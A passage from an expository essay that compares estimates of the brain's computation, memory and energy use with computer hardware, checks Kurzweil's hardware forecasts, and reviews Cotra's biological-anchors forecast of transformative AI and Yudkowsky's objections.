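High estimates usually assume that much of the brain's computation happens inside neurons. In 2005 Kurzweil gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating a particular person's brain, allowing 1,000 calculations per synaptic event for interactions in the dendrites. Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 essay that Kurzweil had relied on outdated neuroscience. Dettmers compared each neuron to an entire convolutional network, the type used for recognizing images, because dendritic spikes let a branch process its inputs before the cell body receives them. His estimate for the brain was higher, at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

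Some inputs to this comparison are doubtful. Dettmers gave the average firing rate as about 200 spikes per second, which is more than the brain's energy supply could sustain. He also listed 10 trillion synapses for the whole brain alongside an average of 25,000 for each neuron in the cerebellum. That average is far too high for granule cells. If three quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons had 25,000 synapses each, the cerebellum alone would contain 1,600 trillion.

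At the other end, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. To compare these figures, the next table divides each by 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, a round number within the range that the energy budget allows.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
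| Kurzweil, 1990s | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 |
| Every neuron imitated by the 8,104-parameter model | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 14,000 |
| Kurzweil's upper bound, 2005 | 10¹⁹ | 100,000 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 11 million |
| Every neuron imitated by Beniaguev's network | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 16 million |

The last column shows how much detail each estimate includes. Dettmers's total is 10 million times Moravec's, but nobody has shown that a brain needs 11 million operations per event to do what it does. Simulations at finer scales require even more computation. Carlsmith cites estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows individual molecules.

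The many published estimates near 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ provide little independent support for one another. Carlsmith found that most of them multiply synapses by spikes and differ mainly in the numbers they use for each. If one synaptic event is worth thousands of operations, they are all too low for the same reason.

The disagreement greatly affects how much hardware is required. One of NVIDIA's Rubin chips has a peak speed 17 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and six chips would exceed the top of his main range. Dettmers's total would require more than 60,000 chips, enough to fill one and a half of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centers. Forecasts based on these estimates therefore depend heavily on which one the forecaster picks.

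### Connections traversed per second

Counting only synaptic events avoids the question of how much arithmetic each one is worth. Supercomputer engineers use a similar measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer receives a huge random network of points and links, called a graph, and traces a path from one point to every other point it can reach. The score is the number of links, or edges, it follows per second. The test mainly measures how fast a computer can move information, not how fast it can calculate.

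AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each synapse as an edge and each synaptic event as one traversal, which gives

1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second ≈ 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

In November 2014 the record for a computer was Sequoia's 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, already within this range. But Sequoia had run Wong and colleagues' simulation far slower than real time, so a computer with a brain-like score is not necessarily fast enough to run a brain-sized network. Following each edge once in a search is simpler than updating billions of neurons every millisecond and delivering their spikes on time.

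The test graphs also differ from brains. They average 32 links per point, compared with several thousand synapses per neuron. Their links are random, whereas many of the brain's connections are short, which may make its traffic easier to handle. AI Impacts also assumed that traversing a link carries about as much information as a spike, and left out communication within neurons.

The project then converted the result into FLOP/s. The few computers it examined achieved about 1.7 billion TEPS per 10¹² FLOP/s, or roughly one traversal per 600 FLOP. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives the 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in Carlsmith's fourth method. This conversion brings back the problem that counting events had avoided, because the ratio depends on how engineers built those computers. A machine with faster arithmetic and the same internal connections would raise the estimate for the brain without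 any change in the brain itself.

### Energy per synaptic event

Synaptic events also allow a comparison of energy use. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and a power of 20 watts. With the lower number of synapses, the brain performs

10¹⁴ × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² synaptic operations per second per watt

With the higher number, the brain performs 35 trillion synaptic events per second for each watt it uses. One watt is one joule per second, so each event takes between 0.03 and 0.3 trillionths of a joule, depending on which number is used. This calculation attributes all of the brain's energy to synaptic events, including the large share that maintains its cells.

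In a survey of 170 AI chips and systems, most were less efficient than the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. Olin-Ammentorp expected the gap to shrink and perhaps close within a decade. Current hardware is already close. Dividing a Rubin chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by its power use in watts, with data-center overhead included, gives

1.75 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2,500 = 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt

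If one synaptic event is worth one FLOP, the chip is as efficient as a brain with 200 trillion synapses that fire 0.7 times a second. If an event is worth 100 FLOP, that brain is 100 times more efficient than the chip. The comparison also depends on the firing rate, because a brain that uses the same 20 watts for fewer spikes scores lower, even if it thinks just as well.

Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy people and language models use to produce words, which doesn't require assigning any value to a synapse. At a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses

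20 watts × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

Language models running on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips used less than this, at an assumed two tokens per word. The human figure includes everything else the brain does while a person talks, such as seeing and keeping the body upright.

Both comparisons favor chips running at full capacity, which usually requires serving many users at once. A single copy of a brain-sized network would not have that advantage. The 348 Rubin chips needed just to store its weights would draw about 870,000 watts at full power, more than 40,000 times as much as a brain.

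## Does reaching the brain's numbers predict human-level performance?

Kurzweil's last premise is that a machine matching the brain's numbers for memory and speed has the hardware for human-level intelligence. People draw three claims from it. The first is that the numbers are necessary, so a machine that falls short of them cannot match a person. The second is that they are sufficient, so any machine that reaches them will match a person. The third is only that they are a rough guide to dates, so human-level AI will arrive at about the time computers pass them.

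Kurzweil believed that matching the brain's capacity was necessary for human-level performance but not sufficient. He also used that capacity to predict dates, several of which have now passed.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for speed

In the 1992 column, Kurzweil predicted that a personal neural computer would match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2012. He started from Ricoh's neural computer, which was 150 million times too slow. He took Moore's law to mean that the number of computing elements and the speed of each one both double every 18 months. A parallel machine gains from both, so its power would quadruple every 18 months:

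4⁵ = 1,024 times in 7.5 years

At that rate, a 150-million-fold increase takes about 20 years. But the speed of individual elements stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, because faster chips ran too hot. If computing power only doubles every 18 months, the same increase takes 27 doublings, or 41 years, which moves the forecast to 2033.

Sequoia, the supercomputer that ran Wong and colleagues' simulation, was close to the benchmark in 2012. Its peak speed was about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but it filled 96 racks.

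In his 1999 book, Kurzweil moved the date to about 2020 and set the price at $1,000. The next table compares both forecasts with the computing power of NVIDIA graphics cards per $1,000 at launch prices. The target is 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

| Card | 32-bit operations per second for $1,000 | Times too slow | 8-bit operations per second for $1,000 | Times too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 690 (2012, $999) | 5.6 × 10¹² | 7,100 | – | – |
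| RTX 3080 (2020, $699) | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 940 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 120 |
| RTX 5080 (2025, $999) | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 710 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 90 |

The 8-bit column is the fairer test, since a synapse's size seems to store fewer than 5 bits. Even so, the 2020 forecast was off by a factor of about 120. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such comparisons cover only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

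Data center chips offer no more computation per dollar than consumer graphics cards. According to Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, the best value among them is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. This measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so at 8 bits $1,000 buys 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same as with the RTX 5080. For $1,000 of hardware to reach Kurzweil's benchmark in 2026, an NVIDIA Rubin chip would have to cost about $440, but chips of that class sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

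Most of the error comes from the assumed pace of progress. In 2001 Kurzweil believed that computing power per dollar doubled every year. Epoch AI examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. Over 15 years, doubling every year gives an increase of about 33,000 times, while doubling every 2.5 years gives an increase of 64 times.

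Kurzweil's own chart shows faster growth than that. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling every 16 months. Some of this increase comes from using less precise numbers. In la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), he credited NVIDIA's B200 chip with 500 billion calculations per second per dollar. That figure matches a price of $40,000 and the chip's highest advertised speed, which applies only to 4-bit numbers. On this generous count, $1,000 bought 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2024, still 80 times too few.

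### Kurzweil's forecasts for memory

The 1992 column predicted that a personal computer would hold the brain's 10¹⁴ values in 2019. The 1999 book predicted that 10¹⁵ bits of memory would cost $1,000 in 2023. Kurzweil based the later forecast on RAM, a computer's fast working memory, which cost about $200 for a billion bits in 1998. At that price 10¹⁵ bits cost $200 million, so the forecast required RAM to become 200,000 times cheaper in 25 years.

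Memory became roughly 800 times cheaper. It retailed for around $4 a gigabyte in 2019 and $2 in 2023. At those prices, $1,000 of memory falls short by the amounts below, assuming one byte for each value in the 1992 forecast.

| Forecast | Needed | RAM for $1,000 | Times too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, for 2019 | 100 terabytes | 0.25 terabytes | 400 |
| 1999, for 2023 | 125 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes | 250 |

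Demand from AI data centers then pushed up the price of RAM, so in early 2026 $1,000 bought less of it than in 2023.

Hard disks came much closer, because at roughly $15 to $20 a terabyte, $1,000 bought about half the required space in both years. But reading a large disk in full takes about a day, so disks could not supply a working network's weights fast enough.

### A lower estimate with the same dates

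Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed fell over the years, as his question-and-answer text from about 2012 already showed. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of *The Singularity is Nearer*, notes that he put it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2005 and at 10¹⁴ in the new book. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a list of points from the book, includes his recollection of arguing in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that about 10¹⁴ would be enough to begin to emulate human intelligence. But the column he had published a few months earlier gave a figure 200 times higher.

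Kurzweil's record looks much better under the lower estimate. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which is about 150 times below the 1999 benchmark but above the new one.

The dates, however, did not change. Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, by conversing so well in text that judges cannot tell it from a person, by 2029. If hardware determined that date, a hundredfold cut in the requirement should have brought it forward by

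log₂(100) × 16 months ≈ 106 months

or nearly nine years. In the *Science Friday* interview he even gave the requirement as "about a trillion calculations per second", which by his own figures would cost about $7. This was probably a slip, but he still attached the year 2029 to it.

Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, when people will merge with AI and become millions of times more intelligent. This date has an even looser connection to the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning in his 2005 book. He estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and he expects that by the mid-2040s the computers built in a single year will have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity should come at a billion times human capacity and not much earlier.

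Kurzweil may still prove closer than most of his critics on when human-level AI will arrive. He recalls that experts at a Stanford conference on his 1999 prediction expected it to take about a century. A 2018 survey cited in his 2024 book put human-level machine intelligence around 2060, and by May 2022 the forecast on the website Metaculus had moved to 2029. Being closer on the timing would not vindicate his hardware forecasts, because a company can build human-level AI long before anyone can buy the hardware for $1,000.

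### What machines below the benchmark can do

If human-level intelligence requires 10¹⁴ connections, smaller models should fall short of people at hard intellectual work. At least one model of known size does not fall short in mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025 for anyone to download, has 685 billion parameters, or one for every 290 synapses in the brain. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard exam for university students on which the best human score was 90.

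Closed models have since gone much further. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked every step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

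The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work, freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

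Neither company discloses how many parameters these models have, but the amount of computation used in training limits the possibilities. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model in Epoch AI's database. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each active parameter and token. If OpenAI used at least 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for its V3 model in 2024, the number of active parameters is at most

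9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 10¹³

or about 5% of the brain's synapses. With 200 trillion active parameters, the same computation would have covered only 0.8 trillion tokens.

The total number of parameters could be higher, because a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters idle. If GPT-6 Astra had as many idle parameters for each active one as Kimi K2, its total could be as high as about 330 trillion. That is an extreme case, since it would take more than 1,100 Rubin chips just to store the weights at one byte each. But the estimate of training computation does not rule it out, so DeepSeekMath-V2 is clearer evidence on storage.

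These results say less about speed. A model with 10¹³ active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs

2 × 10¹³ × 50 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

which is the amount Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain, and a fortieth of Kurzweil's benchmark. Ten thousand such agents together would use 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, far above the benchmark. The famous proofs therefore don't show that a machine can do this work with less computation than a brain.

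A defender of the benchmark can also reply that none of these machines matches a person's general ability. They train on about 150,000 times as much text as a person encounters, which may compensate for having fewer connections. Claude Fable 5.2 failed on most of the freelance projects, and no machine can do the whole job of a plumber or a nurse, who must move around unfamiliar rooms, handle objects and cope with surprises. Much of the brain is devoted to seeing and moving. A machine that could do all of this, and learn it as quickly as a child, might need far more connections.

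Some abilities may still require 10¹⁴ connections, but that is a much narrower claim than that human-level thought in general requires them. If the general claim were true, models with under 10¹² parameters should fail first at the abilities people regard as the height of human intelligence. Instead, such models do better at competition mathematics than at household chores. Size may still limit how quickly a system learns or how many different things it can do, but present models do not show where that limit lies.

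### Synapse counts in children and adults

CerebroSim shows that matching the brain's numbers is not enough to give a machine human-level performance. A defender of the benchmark would naturally answer that CerebroSim's connections are random, whereas a brain's are organized. But brains also differ from one another in size and number of connections, and if the count is even a rough guide to ability, those differences should correlate with it.

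Synapse numbers do not predict performance within one person's life. Huttenlocher (1979), in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, counted synapses in the brains of people who had died at different ages. Newborns already had about as many per unit of volume as adults. Density peaked between ages one and two, at about 50% above the adult average, fell until about 16 and then stayed level until old age. Huttenlocher's densities are several times higher than those of Tang and colleagues, probably because of the older counting method, but he used the same method at every age.

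Petanjek and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, examined the spines on which most excitatory synapses sit. Children had two to three times as many spines per length of dendrite as adults, and the decline continued through the twenties. Adults therefore have less densely packed synapses in this region than young children, even though they reason better.

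A brain can lose a large share of its synapses while becoming more capable, so the adult count is not a threshold that separates adult intelligence from lesser intelligence. The surplus may still help children learn, since the brain can keep the connections that prove useful and remove the rest. *Pre-training under infinite compute* suggests that a network needs more parameters to learn than to hold what it has learned, which would fit this explanation.

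Among adults, brain size is only weakly related to intelligence test scores. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) combined results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Squared, that means about 6% of the variation in scores is associated with brain volume. Volume is only a stand-in for the number of synapses, which no one can count in a living person.

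### Elephants and whales

Differences between species are larger. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2014) reports cell counts for an African elephant's brain, obtained with the isotropic fractionator. The next table compares them with the human figures and with the neocortical count for the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen and colleagues, 2014).

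| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | not counted | 37 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them are in its cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel takes this as support for counting neurons in the cerebral cortex instead, where people have many more than elephants. The comparison is stronger evidence against total neuron count as a measure than against synapse count, because most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which have few synapses each.

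The pilot whale is harder to dismiss as a counterexample, because its neocortex has about twice as many neurons as a human one, yet pilot whales show no sign of language or mathematics. Mortensen's group made the count by stereology in ten animals. Herculano-Houzel has questioned such high counts for whales, because the rules that fit related land mammals predict far fewer neurons. There is also no comparable count of the whale's synapses. The human neocortex would still have more synapses in total if each whale neuron had less than half as many as a human neuron.

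The comparison is not entirely fair, because an animal that has no hands and lives in the ocean, where it cannot make fire, has little opportunity to show some kinds of intelligence. This matters for the benchmark because what a brain can do depends on the body and culture it develops in, and a count of its parts leaves both out.

### People with half a brain or no cerebellum

Some people live with far fewer synapses than the benchmark requires. In a hemispherectomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had the operation as children, and all six had preserved language skills. The networks in the remaining half resembled those in ordinary brains, but the connections between networks were stronger.

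People who lose half their connections in this operation also keep well over half their ability to recognize faces and words, which is relevant to Kurzweil's emphasis on patterns. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested 40 people who had the operation in childhood. The participants could tell whether two faces or two words were the same with more than 80% accuracy, somewhat below people with both hemispheres.

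After the operation, patients usually have a weak hand on one side and cannot see half of their field of view. Many score well below average on intelligence tests, often because of the disease that made surgery necessary. Outcomes are better when the damage happens early, while the other half of the brain can still take over. A hundred trillion synapses shaped by a childhood of learning can support a conversation, but not everything a typical adult can do.

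The cerebellum contains four fifths of the brain's neurons, and a few people are born without one. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness. Her speech was not intelligible until she was six, and she did not walk without help until she was seven. As an adult she had moderate problems with movement and mild mental impairment, but she was married with a daughter. This is a problem for estimates that multiply neurons by an average number of connections, because most of the neurons they count contribute little to the intelligence the estimates are supposed to explain.

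### Cotra's biological anchors

The cases so far are evidence against a threshold at the brain's numbers, but a forecaster who accepts them all could still use the brain to estimate roughly when AI will arrive. The most detailed attempt is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

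Kurzweil had asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain, but Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a good enough model, which takes far more computation. She began with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it to 10¹⁶ because she assumed engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's. She then considered several ways to estimate training computation from the brain and called them anchors.

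| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or so | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
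| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all the brains in our ancestry | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person reaches the age of 30 in about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹. For the neural-network anchors, the calculation has the form

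training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of samples × seconds per sample

Suppose a model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ samples to train. If it can learn from each second separately, as a model does when it predicts the next word, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If it gets feedback only after 1,000 seconds, training takes 10³³ FLOP. The time before feedback can therefore affect the total more than the estimate of the brain's computation does, and neuroscience does not establish how long that time should be.

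Cotra combined the anchors into a middle estimate of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years, that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that companies would spend more on training. Under these assumptions, the median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with about a 15% chance of it arriving by 2036.

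### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main objection was that brains and computers use resources so differently that how much one consumes implies almost nothing about how much the other needs. He noted that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

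In his view, the computation needed for AGI depends on what researchers know. They could build AGI on modest hardware if they understood enough, but might need something like a rerun of evolution if they had no understanding at all. The date of AGI therefore depends mostly on when researchers find the right ideas. An estimate of how much computation 2020's algorithms would need is irrelevant if researchers succeed with different ones.

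Yudkowsky also saw a pattern in earlier forecasts. In 1988, Moravec used the brain to forecast human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's median was 30 years after she wrote, which matches an old joke that AI is always 30 years away. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than that, so he was not objecting that her forecast was too optimistic about technology.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the framework is more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. If existing methods would probably work with enough computation, and companies will be able to afford that much within some number of decades, AGI probably won't take much longer than that, and new ideas could bring it sooner. This is a reasonable defense, but a bound lacks most of the precision that makes a median date interesting.

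Another reply is that computation, unlike electric power, has held AI back. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives the example of Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the Perceptron. In 1964 Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that stacking many layers would overcome its limitations, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. The hardware to make such networks practical came only decades later. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power available for a given price grew about 2.8 billion-fold.

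This supports a link between hardware and progress, but it doesn't show that the brain is the right measure of how much hardware is enough. In 2012, AlexNet recognized objects in photographs with less than a millionth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Someone who knew only the trend in computing could have predicted that neural networks would improve, but not what they would be able to do at each size.

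### How the forecast looks in 2026

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The economy has not yet changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but its inputs can be checked.

Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 1,000 times the lifetime anchor, which is the computation a brain performs while growing up. Matching that anchor was therefore not enough for transformative AI, as Cotra expected when she gave it a weight of only 5%. Astra's training computation is also about 100 million times less than her middle estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP.

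That gap is smaller than it looks, because algorithms have improved since 2020. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, much faster than Cotra assumed. If that pace held from mid-2020 to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the requirement halved about nine times, and the model is equivalent to

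9.4 × 10²⁶ × 630 ≈ 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP

with 2020's algorithms. Our World in Data puts the growth in training computation for notable models at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The next table shows when training would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms if that growth continued or slowed to a doubling each year.

| Growth in training computation | Requirement halves every | Year the total reaches 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|
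| 4.3 times a year | 8 months | 2031 |
| 2 times a year | 8 months | 2033 |
| 4.3 times a year | 2.5 years | 2036 |
| 2 times a year | 2.5 years | 2044 |

These calculations show how much the date changes while the estimate of the brain stays the same. They are not forecasts of AGI, since 10³⁵ could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and growth of 4.3 times a year may soon become unaffordable.

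Changing the brain estimate has a smaller effect. In Cotra's model, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many samples, so training takes 63 times as much computation. That adds less than two years in the first row and a little over four in the last. Kurzweil was right that a large error in the brain's numbers need not shift a forecast date by much. Even with perfect measurements of those numbers, a forecaster would not know the date, because it depends far more on how fast spending and algorithms change.
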